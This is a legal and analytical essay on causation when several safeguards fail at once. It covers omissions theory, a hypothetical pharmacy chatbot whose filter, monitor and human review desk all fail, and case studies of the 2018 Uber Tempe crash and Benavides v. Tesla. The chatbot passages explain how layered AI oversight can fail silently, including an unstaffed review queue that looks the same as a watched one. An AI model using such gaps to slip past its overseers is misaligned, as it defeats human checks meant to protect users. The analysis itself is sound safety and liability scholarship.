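Enno Fischer proposes a causal model in which the firm and the driver have the same role. Let *R* be 1 if the firm repairs the brakes and *A* be 1 if the driver applies them; each is otherwise 0. The brakes operate only if *R* and *A* are both 1, and if they do not, the car hits the pedestrian. Swapping *R* and *A* leaves the model unchanged, so any definition of cause that depends only on the model's structure must give the firm and the driver the same status. Under the definition that Halpern published with Judea Pearl in 2005, both omissions are causes. Under Halpern's later definition, each omission is part of a cause.

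Someone who thinks that only the driver's omission was a cause could object that the model assumes the two failures are alike. Enno Fischer therefore tries to build a model in which the driver's omission has priority. In this model, brakes "fail" only when someone applies them and they don't work, so the brakes in the story did not fail, because nobody applied them. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that the driver had pressed the pedal, the pedestrian escapes, so the driver's omission is the only cause. But this model needs a direct link from the pedal to the pedestrian's safety that bypasses the brakes, and there is no such link in the story.

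New evidence could distinguish the driver's failure from the firm's. If the driver could have steered away from the pedestrian, he had a way to prevent the injury that did not depend on the brakes. His failure to act, but not the firm's failure to repair the brakes, would then be a cause of the injury. Evidence that the driver knew the brakes were bad would support the opposite conclusion, because the firm's failure to repair them would then explain his failure to act.

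We could also count both omissions as causes by removing them together. If the firm had repaired the brakes and the driver had used them, there would have been no injury. Wright and Puppe (2016) report that the legal scholar Steel would accept this aggregate test for several omissions, though not for several acts. They object that it lets in irrelevant facts. If the car also had a broken radio, putting the brakes, the driver's inattention and the radio right together would have prevented the injury, even though the radio had nothing to do with it. Halpern's definition excludes the radio by requiring the smallest group of conditions that makes the difference. Wright and Puppe also object that the aggregate test cannot distinguish duplicative causes from pre-empted conditions, but this objection has less force here because people disagree about whether there was any pre-emption.

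Yuval Abrams, whose work Enno Fischer cites, denies that omissions are causes. For Abrams, the driver caused the injury by hitting the pedestrian. The failure to brake matters because it removes a defence the driver might otherwise have had. A person can still be liable for an omission, but that liability depends on a duty to act. When everyone involved merely failed to do something, as when two doctors each miss a different fatal condition in the same patient, Abrams thinks the answer depends partly on moral considerations.

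Wright and Puppe hold the opposite view, that omissions and other absences play a part in every causal process involving human action. A court might not need to settle this dispute, because under the law it already considers whether someone had a duty to act. But on Abrams's view, the driver and the firm have different roles for a reason unrelated to which omission came first.

### Unread instructions and the argument from policy

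The same problem arises in product-warning cases often enough that courts have developed several rules for it. In David Fischer's example, a manufacturer's motor-home manual does not say how tight the wheel nuts should be. The buyer never opens the manual and overtightens the nuts, and a wheel comes off. The motor home hits another car and injures a passenger.

Many courts would clear the manufacturer because the buyer would not have read the instruction. A Louisiana court did this in *Safeco Insurance Co. v. Baker* (1987). The manufacturer of a prefabricated fireplace had written a clearer set of instructions but did not supply it. A carpenter installed the fireplace wrongly without reading most of the instructions that came with it, and the house caught fire. The court held the carpenter liable, not the manufacturer.

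Other courts ask only whether the sale of the product caused the harm, not whether a better warning would have changed anything. Others presume that the user would have read and followed a proper warning. Some of these courts let the manufacturer rebut the presumption by showing that this particular user did not read labels, which produces the same result as *Safeco*. In Oklahoma the manufacturer must show that a warning would not have changed the behaviour of a reasonable person, so a plaintiff who never reads labels can still win.

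The details of these cases can matter more than the choice of test. Enno Fischer notes that other guests in *Weeks* escaped through the windows, so the guest who died may have had a way out even without a fire escape. The carpenter in *Safeco* might have had other ways to learn how to install a fireplace.

In another example, a can of spray paint has a prominent warning about fumes but none about fire. A painter throws the can away without reading the label, and it explodes when someone burns the rubbish. Most people asked about this case picked the missing warning as the cause. Enno Fischer suggests that a prominent warning about explosions might have caught the painter's attention. If so, the two omissions were not independent, because the missing warning helps explain why the painter did not read the label.

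David Fischer concludes that when two omissions are each enough for the harm, no definition of "cause" can settle who is liable, so courts must decide on policy grounds. One is the incentive that liability creates. In his example, renting a car to a particular driver is worth 2.5 to the firm, repairing the brakes costs 1, and an accident costs the pedestrian 200. There is a 1 per cent chance of an accident in which the driver would not brake, and a 2 per cent chance of one in which the driver would.

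Repairs prevent only the accidents in which the driver brakes. Renting out a repaired car therefore has a total value to society of 2.5 − 1 − (0.01 × 200) = −0.5, while not renting has a value of 0, so it would be better not to rent to this driver. But if the firm is not liable when the driver fails to brake, it expects to gain 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, so it rents. Making it liable for both kinds of accident removes that incentive.

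The example assumes that the driver could not have rented elsewhere and that the firm is liable even when it takes care. If the harm would have happened without the defendant's business, liability may only discourage useful activity or add legal costs. A court might therefore ask what the pharmacy would have done without M's vendor. This argument for liability is weak if the pharmacy would have bought a similar monitor from someone else, and stronger if it would have kept the chatbot offline.

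David Fischer also argues from fairness that a pedestrian should not go without compensation just because two people were careless instead of one. This argument does not help someone who was hurt after carelessly ignoring a label, since that person is responsible for one of the omissions. Fischer would therefore usually clear the manufacturer when the user is the victim, but when the victim is a bystander, he would often let a jury decide whether the manufacturer's omission was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

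The pharmacy's customer is more like the bystander, because the customer had no part in running the safeguards. But a court that follows the Third Restatement or the majority in *Doull* would avoid the phrase "substantial factor", so it would need another instruction and would have to decide openly whether the policy reasons justify liability.

### The silent monitor and the empty desk

Suppose the pharmacy stopped staffing the review desk a month before M missed the dangerous reply. F is off, as before, and its failure is still a but-for cause. The theories disagree about whether M's miss and the empty desk are also causes.

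| Approach | Rental car | Monitor and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither | Neither |
| Wright in 1985 and 2001 | Driver | M's miss |
| Wright in 2025 | Firm | Empty desk |
| Enno Fischer's symmetrical model | Both | Both |
| David Fischer | Policy decides | Policy decides |

On Wright's earlier view, M's flag is like pressing the brake pedal. The pharmacist acts only when a flag arrives, and none did, so the empty desk had no effect. On the later view, M and H could no longer stop a reply once the desk was empty, so M's failure to flag the reply could not make them fail. For Abrams, neither omission is a cause, and liability depends on the duties the vendor and the pharmacy each had.

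The earlier view is less secure than the table suggests. M's flag also resembles the turn signal in *Rouleau*, which would have done no good because the other driver was not looking. A court that followed *Rouleau* might say that M's failure to raise a flag did not matter because nobody was there to see it.

It also depends on how the pharmacy connects its safeguards. Suppose M and H each read every reply separately, and the pipeline blocks a reply only if both vote to block it. As before, it stops a dangerous reply only if neither safeguard fails. But M and H are now like the two switches, so under Wright's earlier view, both failures would be causes. He could defend the difference by arguing that causation concerns how the harm happened, not how good the protection was. Still, the vendor's liability would change because of a design choice that made the customer no safer.

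The later view requires us to decide when each safeguard failed. M missed the reply that night, but its vendor may have set the threshold two months earlier. If M was bound to miss such a reply from then on, M failed before the staffing decision, and the empty desk no longer counts as a cause. It is hard to see why the customer's claim against the vendor should depend on which mistake came first.

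It also matters whether a failure could still have been corrected in time. A driver cannot repair brakes in the seconds before a collision, but a pharmacist may be able to get back to a desk. If a flag would have paged someone in time to stop the reply, the safeguard could still have worked despite the empty desk. M's miss would then be a but-for cause, and there would be no puzzle.

If the two failures were independent, counting both as causes seems easiest to defend. That answer does not depend on how old a setting is or the order in which messages travel, and it fits the Third Restatement's example of three people leaning on a car. But the pharmacy could not be sure a court would agree, because *Rouleau* and *Safeco* each cleared the party that had failed to provide the safeguard.

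An investigator should first check whether the failures were independent. The pharmacy might have stopped staffing the desk because M had flagged nothing for weeks. If a lower threshold would have produced regular flags, kept a pharmacist at the desk and caught the reply, the vendor's mistake is a but-for cause. Or the vendor might have raised the threshold because nobody was answering the flags, in which case the staffing decision may be the but-for cause. The investigator could learn more from emails about why the desk was empty than from a theory of omissions.

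### Broken safeguards that nobody calls on

On Wright's earlier view, the review desk could stay empty for years and cause harm only if M flagged a dangerous reply. A poor monitor would therefore protect the pharmacy from liability better than a good one would. The later view gives the vendor similar protection, because once the desk is empty, M can miss every dangerous reply without causing harm, even if the vendor doesn't know that nobody is reading the flags.

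The choice between the views matters most when one of the failures is nobody's fault. Suppose M's vendor took every reasonable precaution, but the pharmacy was negligent in leaving the desk empty. The earlier view counts M's miss as a cause, but the vendor breached no duty. It does not count the empty desk as a cause, so the customer could recover from the contractor who left F off but not from the pharmacy for leaving the desk empty. On the later view, the empty desk was a cause, so the customer could also make a claim against the pharmacy for leaving it empty.

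The pharmacy might answer that M would have missed the reply even if a pharmacist had been at the desk. Wright's "no worse off" limit on damages applies to harm that would have happened without any wrongdoing. It does not apply here, because if nobody had done anything wrong, F would have been on and would have blocked the reply.

A safeguard that nobody uses may also leave little evidence that it is broken. A review queue with no flags looks the same whether or not a pharmacist is watching it. To apply Wright's later view, an investigator would need to know when the desk became empty. The logs from the night of the accident may not show this, so staff rotas and past tests would be better evidence.

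Leaving the desk empty can still be a breach. *Saunders* is clearer about the duty to check a safeguard than about causation. Sayre held that a firm renting out cars for public roads must take reasonable care to inspect them, a duty it owes to other people on the road as well as to the driver. The inspection should include the simple tests that a sensible person would think of, given the car's intended use. For the pharmacy, one such test would be to send a harmless test flag to the review desk every shift and see whether anyone answers.

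## The 2018 Uber test-car death: how investigators named causes

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving division had installed its own driving system in the car, a Volvo XC90. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the system went wrong. Like the pharmacy's chatbot, the car had several safeguards and all of them failed, but in this case cameras and sensors recorded what most of them did.

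The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used these recordings to reconstruct the crash. The times and speeds below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | Vasquez looks down |
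| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | A laser sensor detects her; the software now classifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
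| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object again, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; the software detects an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| About 1 | 43 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Vasquez turns the wheel, which switches off the driving system |

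Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software did not work out where she was going. Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. Although Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, each reclassification made the software treat her as a new object that was either standing still or moving along the next lane.

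Once the software did predict a collision, Uber's emergency rules applied. If avoiding the collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, the software delayed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. The delay gave the software time to rule out a false alarm and the operator time to take over, although nothing told the operator that it had begun. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently.

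### Changing one braking rule at a time

If Uber had removed only the one-second pause, the software would have calculated, 1.2 seconds before impact, that it could not avoid the collision within its braking limit, and it would still have slowed the car gently. If Uber had removed only the rule against braking hard just to soften a crash, hard braking would have begun 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to slow the car much. Removing either rule alone would therefore have made little difference, much like correcting only M's silence or only H's absence in the pharmacy case.

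Removing both settings would have helped, but a third setting limited how much. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the crash. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from then on, it would have reached that point at about 17 mph instead of 39. But Uber also capped how quickly braking could build up, and with that cap the car would still have been going 30 mph or more. An engineer who tested one change at a time might have concluded that none of the three settings mattered much. After the crash, Uber changed all three.

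Better prediction would have made these settings irrelevant. Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian about 290 feet away, 4.5 seconds before the actual impact, and avoided her. Stopping within that distance requires braking at a little over 2 metres per second squared, so there would have been no emergency.

This is good evidence that the failure to predict Herzberg's path was a but-for cause of her death. It is weaker evidence of what software careful engineers would have been using in March, because Uber's engineers wrote the later software knowing about the crash. But Uber knew about jaywalkers before the crash. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators routinely met people crossing mid-block, and Uber trained the operators to watch for them.

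### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving the car. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that their radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems. The companies solved both problems after the crash.

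To find out what the disabled system would have done, Volvo simulated the crash 20 times, varying Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver didn't react, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of the 20 runs because it slowed enough for her to get across. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

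This is about as direct as but-for evidence gets, but the 17 out of 20 is not a probability, because Volvo chose the variations and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed at which the NTSB says the system could help a pedestrian.

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, tested the same Volvo model by driving it at the speed of the Tempe car towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Claims Journal (2018) reported that David Zuby, the research chief of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also thought the Volvo system would have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB was more cautious, concluding that it "might have" done so. Civil courts require only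 that a claim be more likely true than not, so a plaintiff with this evidence would have had a strong case that switching off the system was a but-for cause.

### The operator and her supervisors

Vasquez could brake or steer at any time without waiting for an alert. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. She had spent about a third of the drive looking towards the bottom of the centre console, and her streaming account was playing a television show the whole time.

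A critic writing for Visual Expert disputed that estimate, concluding that some normal drivers would not have avoided the collision. The car's video cannot settle the question because it makes the road look much darker than investigators found it at the same time of night.

Until autumn 2017, about six months before the crash, Uber put two people in each test car, one ready to drive and one noting events on a laptop. It dropped the second person so that it could run more cars, after a new tablet made the notes easier to enter. Vasquez was therefore alone. A colleague in the passenger seat could probably have done little more than warn her, so this safeguard would still have depended on her response. But a colleague's presence might have kept her from watching television earlier in the evening, because few people would do that at the wheel with a co-worker beside them.

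Uber's oversight also affected safety through the operator's behavior. A camera faced Vasquez, but Uber seldom reviewed such recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at hers. Managers usually checked after someone reported a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones, and they retrained nine and dismissed nine. Whether a check would have caught Vasquez depends on how she behaved on earlier shifts.

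Arizona's role was less direct. The state did not require companies that tested with an operator in the car to submit an application or safety plan, so nothing prompted it to ask how Uber would keep its operators attentive.

| Layer | Type | Would it have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's detection and path prediction | Dependent chain with Uber's braking | Yes, in Uber's simulation |
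| Uber's emergency braking rules | Dependent chain with detection | Little, unless Uber changed several at once |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Independent backup | Yes in 17 of 20 simulations; a much slower impact in 3 |
| Operator | Independent backup | Probably, with two to four seconds to respond |
| Second operator | Dependent chain through the operator | Plausible, but nobody tested it |
| Company oversight | Dependent chain through the operator | Plausible, but nobody tested it |
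| State oversight | Dependent chain through the company | Unknown |

Uber's driving system as a whole was a third independent backup, alongside Volvo's brakes and Vasquez. Herzberg would probably have lived if any one of the three had not failed, so each failure is a but-for cause of her death, and neither Uber nor Vasquez can use the other's failure as a defence.

It is harder to say whether the failures of oversight were causes, because they mattered only if better supervision would have changed what Vasquez did. The NTSB thought it would have, and concluded that inadequate oversight contributed to her long distraction.

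### One probable cause and several contributing factors

Congress requires the NTSB to determine the probable cause of the accidents it investigates. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works, as contributing factors. It attributed all three to Uber's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

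The NTSB gives no test for telling a probable cause from a contributing factor, and the but-for test cannot distinguish them either. The evidence that Volvo's automatic braking would have prevented the crash is at least as strong as the evidence that an attentive driver would have, yet the statement of probable cause does not mention the braking system. In its findings, the agency wrote that switching the system off "increased the risks" of testing, but that Uber's failure to address driver complacency "contributed to the crash". The simulations would have supported "contributed to the crash" for both.

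The ranking makes more sense as a judgment about roles. Vasquez was the last person who could have acted, she was breaking a rule, and Uber had made her the main protection in an emergency. Another investigator could reasonably have put Uber first for relying on one unsupervised person. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, agreed with the findings but added a statement accusing Uber's managers of complacency too, for dropping the second operator when everything seemed to be going well.

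Under federal regulations, the NTSB's investigations have no opposing parties and do not determine anyone's liability, and a statute bars the use of its reports in civil actions for damages. The agency explains that liability is irrelevant to its task of improving safety. These rules probably also make companies more willing to help. Uber and Volvo both took part in the investigation, and both ran simulations that would have been useful to a plaintiff's lawyer.

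Uber settled with Herzberg's family within days, as Fortune (2018) reported, so no civil court ruled on the crash or divided the fault between Uber and Vasquez. In a later case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury did divide fault between a carmaker and a driver.

### What the recommendations were meant to repair

The NTSB named the operator's failure as the probable cause, but it addressed none of its six recommendations to operators. Two went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Companies could voluntarily send the agency reports on their own safety measures, but the agency had no process for judging whether those measures were adequate. The NTSB asked it to require the reports and evaluate them, including how each company monitored its operators' attention.

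In two more recommendations, the investigators asked Arizona to make every company that wanted to test self-driving cars submit an application with a plan for dealing with crashes and inattentive operators. Experts would review the applications before the state granted permits. In the fifth, the investigators asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same, since 21 of them had no rules for such tests. In the last, they asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system, which is a formal process for finding and controlling risks. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan at the time of the crash.

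These choices fit the evidence on complacency. People are very poor at watching for rare failures, and they get worse as the machine becomes more reliable, so replacing Vasquez with another lone operator would have fixed little. Uber had already made the more immediate fixes when it resumed testing in December 2018. It left Volvo's automatic emergency braking on, put two people in each car, and installed a camera that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also cut its top testing speed from 45 mph to 25.

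### Who was prosecuted

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, the operator. Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. In a letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. She also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and when. Whether Vasquez's inattention was a but-for cause of the death depends on the same question.

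Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone, and said a crash was "not a question of if but when" (Newsday, 2023).

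Negligent homicide requires proof that the defendant caused a death, while endangerment requires only that the defendant put someone at risk. The plea therefore did not settle whether Vasquez caused the death, nor did it resolve a dispute about what she was looking at. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If that is right, Uber's share of the responsibility looks larger, though Vasquez was still not watching the road.

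### The nearest human

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human operator can protect an automated system by taking the blame for a failure they had limited control over, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose instruments misled them about the cooling water. She is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and she does not think this always happens. The press blamed the computer, for example, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.

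Part of the Tempe record fits this idea well. Elish quotes the local police chief, who said soon after the crash that Uber would likely not be at fault and that charges against Vasquez, the backup driver, were possible. She was the only person prosecutors charged. Yet Uber had given her a task that people do badly and had removed the second operator from the car. It had also designed the car to rely on her in an emergency, but the car sounded no alarm until 0.2 seconds before impact.

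The idea fits Vasquez's conduct less well. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she had the information she needed. She had a clear view of the road, working brakes and at least three weeks of training, and she had completed the route 73 times. Police called the crash "entirely avoidable" (Insurance Journal, 2019), and the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

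Complacency also explains drifting attention better than it explains streaming a television show. Vasquez's account began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. Dozens of uneventful trips may have convinced her that this was safe, but she chose to play the show, and Uber's rules forbade using a phone at the wheel.

Blaming Vasquez also did not protect the technology for long. Arizona's governor ordered Uber to stop its tests eight days after the crash, and the NTSB devoted far more of its findings to Uber than to Vasquez. In 2020 Uber announced that it was selling its self-driving division to a start-up, Aurora, for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

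So it was fair to hold Vasquez responsible for her part in the death. Elish's idea is more useful for explaining how the prosecution could make her part look like the only one. Uber's failures were but-for causes too, and Polk never explained why they carried no criminal liability. There may have been a good reason. Crimes usually require a guilty state of mind as well as causation, and that state of mind can be harder to prove against a company than against someone a camera recorded looking away from the road.

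Some companies have since removed the operator from the car. In 2019, only Waymo had California's permission to test without a driver inside, and it had not yet started. It now carries passengers without a driver, so if one of its cars hits a pedestrian, there is no operator inside to blame.

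## Benavides v. Tesla: a jury divides fault between driver and carmaker

Most cars that can steer themselves still require a driver to supervise. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami had to decide how to divide the fault for a fatal crash involving such a car between the driver and the manufacturer.

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was on. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

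Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. Two of their claims reached the jury: that Autopilot had a defective design, and that Tesla had not properly warned drivers about the system's limits. Both were strict liability claims, which require proof that the product was defective instead of proof that the manufacturer breached a duty by being careless.

### What each safeguard did

*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes the evidence in detail. In it, Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims and expert testimony the jury could hear.

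| Safeguard | What happened | Would it have prevented the crash? |
|---|---|---|
| 45 mph speed limit | McGee overrode it with the accelerator | Probably not, but the impact would have been slower |
| Attention monitor | It sensed his hands on the wheel and gave no alert as he neared the junction | Only by getting him to look up |
| Lockout after repeated warnings | He could clear it by parking for a moment | Only by making him drive more attentively |
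| Road restriction | It existed only as advice in the manual | Only by making him drive more attentively |
| Forward collision warning | It did not sound | Only if it sounded early and he reacted |
| Automatic emergency braking | It did not brake | Yes, if it had braked in time |
| Driver | He was looking down | Yes |

Autopilot combined cruise control with automatic steering. Off the highway, cruise control limited the car to 45 mph unless the driver pressed the accelerator. McGee pressed it for more than 30 seconds before the crash, and the car kept steering itself. Cruise control did not brake while his foot was on the pedal. The car displayed a message stating this 66 seconds before the crash, when he was about a mile from the junction.

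The attention monitor measured the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, not where the driver was looking. Three warnings led to a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. After a strikeout, he would pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. This took him two and a half minutes on average. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout, and one more warning would have caused a second.

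But McGee had a hand on the wheel as he reached for the phone. In a motion asking Bloom to set the verdict aside, Tesla (2025) wrote that the car had detected his hands continuously for at least the last 20 seconds before the crash. Tesla also counted one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. The court's order mentions only two alerts in the last 66 seconds: the message about braking and a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot shut itself off. If both accounts are right, the other three warnings came more than a minute before the crash and could not have alerted McGee to the junction.

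The owner's manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads. Tesla let drivers use it on Card Sound Road, although the company could have used the car's navigation data to identify the type of road and switch automatic steering off.

Only emergency braking and McGee could have stopped the car by themselves, so they were independent backups. The collision warning, the attention monitor, the lockout and a road restriction all depended on McGee responding.

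### Was McGee the only cause?

Tesla argued before and after the trial that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. McGee told the police he had looked down and run the stop sign. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed, and that nothing had prevented him from stopping. He also knew the car would not brake for a stop sign. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash.

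This is overwhelming evidence that McGee's inattention was a but-for cause, but it does not rule out others. Tesla made much the same argument as the contractor who left the pharmacy's filter off and said another layer should have caught the reply. Bloom answered that under Florida law an injury can have several proximate causes, and a proximate cause need not be the main one.

Tesla's better argument was that McGee would have crashed whatever the design of the car. If so, no defect in Autopilot was a but-for cause. The plaintiffs had to show that the injuries would not have happened without the defect, and that the defect was more likely than not a "substantial factor" in causing them, so Tesla was entitled to win if the chances were even.

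### Braking for a parked car

A few days after the verdict, Wright wrote that the jury was right to treat both Tesla and McGee as causes. He thought the jury had found both negligent, although the claims against Tesla did not require negligence. He faulted Tesla's design for not making the driver watch the road and for not making the car brake before a collision, since a driver could override the brakes by pressing the accelerator.

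Wright considered the failure to brake a but-for cause without adding any condition. He contrasted the case with *Saunders*, where the rental car's defective brakes would have kept the driver from stopping even if the driver had tried. McGee's brakes worked, so he could have stopped the car whatever the automatic system did, and the system could have stopped it while he was looking down.

The distances in the court's order support Wright. The car's computer detected the stop sign from about 61 metres away. A reconstruction by one of Tesla's experts put the Tahoe about 42 metres beyond the sign, so the car was then about 103 metres from the Tahoe, or 3.7 seconds at 62 mph. Automatic braking from that point at slightly under 4 metres per second squared, not much more than half the limit Uber had set for its test cars, would have stopped the car in that distance and prevented the crash.

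A warning at the same point might also have been enough. If McGee had taken 1.5 seconds to react, he would have needed to brake at just over 6 metres per second squared, which is hard but possible on a dry road. A warning two seconds later would have been almost useless.

Tesla responded that no car sold in 2019 would have braked or warned the driver in time. Its expert Ryan Harrington tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from that model year. Bloom excluded daytime tests of the cars approaching the rear of a target at 25 mph, because they were too unlike the crash. She allowed night tests of them driving at about 60 mph towards the side of a vehicle, including one that recreated the junction with its signs, flashing light and a black Tahoe. Tesla reported that none of the cars could have avoided the collision.

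The plaintiffs objected that Harrington had left the other cars' driver-assistance features off, while McGee's Autopilot was on. The criticism is fair, but according to Tesla, the plaintiffs never tried to show that any 2019 car could have stopped. The plaintiffs' crash-reconstruction expert, the engineer Alan Moore, also listed likely reasons the emergency brakes had not come on, including the darkness, the car's speed and the angle of the Tahoe.

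These tests concern whether the lack of braking was a defect, so they do not contradict Wright on causation. If Tesla had no duty to sell a car that would brake in this situation, then the car's failure to brake is like a filter missing something even though its operator took every reasonable precaution.

Florida law supported arguments on both sides of that question. A product can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the plaintiff does not have to prove that a better design existed. McGee testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. But jurors must also consider the state of the art when the product was made, and Tesla argued that consumers could not reasonably expect a feature that no car had.

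The plaintiffs stressed that the car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did nothing. Tesla replied that the detections came from software that ran in the background to collect data for future features and had no connection to the brakes. It added that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms, and perhaps collisions with cars behind. Uber had given a similar reason for delaying its test car's brakes. The argument that the car should have braked is the plaintiffs' clearest on causation, but it looks like their weakest on defect because nobody seems to have identified a 2019 car that solved this problem.

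The two sides also disagreed about the accelerator. Tesla said that a car should not stop while its driver is pressing the accelerator. But both sides accepted that Autopilot stayed engaged if the driver pressed the pedal up to 20 per cent, and that McGee had not pressed it further. The jury could reasonably have thought that he wanted to go faster, not to take over from the system.

That would be harder to argue about a driver who pressed the accelerator to the floor, because a fully pressed pedal is a much clearer command and gives a carmaker a better reason to let it override the brakes. If the driver had mistaken the accelerator for the brake, a better attention monitor would not have helped either, because the driver might have been looking straight at the obstacle.

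### Keeping McGee's eyes on the road

Wright was more careful about Tesla's failure to make the driver watch the road. He wrote that it was a but-for cause only if McGee would have noticed the danger and braked in time had he been made to watch. The evidence easily meets that condition, because McGee could have seen the junction for about 11 seconds, drove the road every week, and had stopped at that sign dozens of times.

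But Wright's condition is met only if a better design would have kept McGee's eyes on the road, which no attention monitor can guarantee. The plaintiffs' experts proposed three changes, and each could work only by changing McGee's behaviour.

The most direct safeguard would have been a camera facing the driver. Mary Cummings, a professor who studies the safety of autonomous systems, testified for the plaintiffs that monitoring a driver's face works better than measuring force on the wheel. The crash illustrates her point, since McGee's hands were on the wheel while he was looking at the floor. Tesla responded that only four cars used such cameras at the time, and that it was speculation to say one would have made McGee look up. A camera that sounded an alarm after several seconds would have helped if he had spent a long time searching for the phone, but not if he had only looked down to grab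 it quickly.

Moore proposed disabling automatic steering for a week after each strikeout. Tesla objected that earlier lockouts would have changed the timing of later strikeouts, so nobody could say whether McGee would have been locked out on 25 April. Bloom called this argument persuasive but left it for the jury to weigh.

The objection is weaker than it seems. If McGee had started that drive under a lockout, he would have had no automatic steering at the junction. If he had started with the feature available and driven as he did, that day's strikeout would have disabled it before he got there. He could have kept it only by driving differently, perhaps because he feared losing it for a week. Moore thought this fear would have made McGee more careful, partly because of conversations with Tesla owners who faced a similar rule. Bloom agreed with Tesla that these conversations were hardly an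 "empirical study", but noted that Tesla itself had since adopted a seven-day suspension.

The third change was to block Autopilot on roads it was not meant for. General Motors already did this with Super Cruise, and in 2017 the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla pointed out that Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and that more than 70 other models with driver assistance had no such restriction. Causation is simpler for a road restriction than for a lockout, though, because the restriction would certainly have left McGee without Autopilot on Card Sound Road.

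Both the lockout and the road restriction therefore raise the question of whether McGee would have crashed if he had been steering the car himself. The plaintiffs' experts made damaging concessions about this. Moore agreed that people used their phones while driving long before Autopilot, that other drivers run the same stop sign without it, and that McGee might have been distracted and hit the Tahoe anyway. Cummings said it would be speculative to claim that McGee would not have been using his phone.

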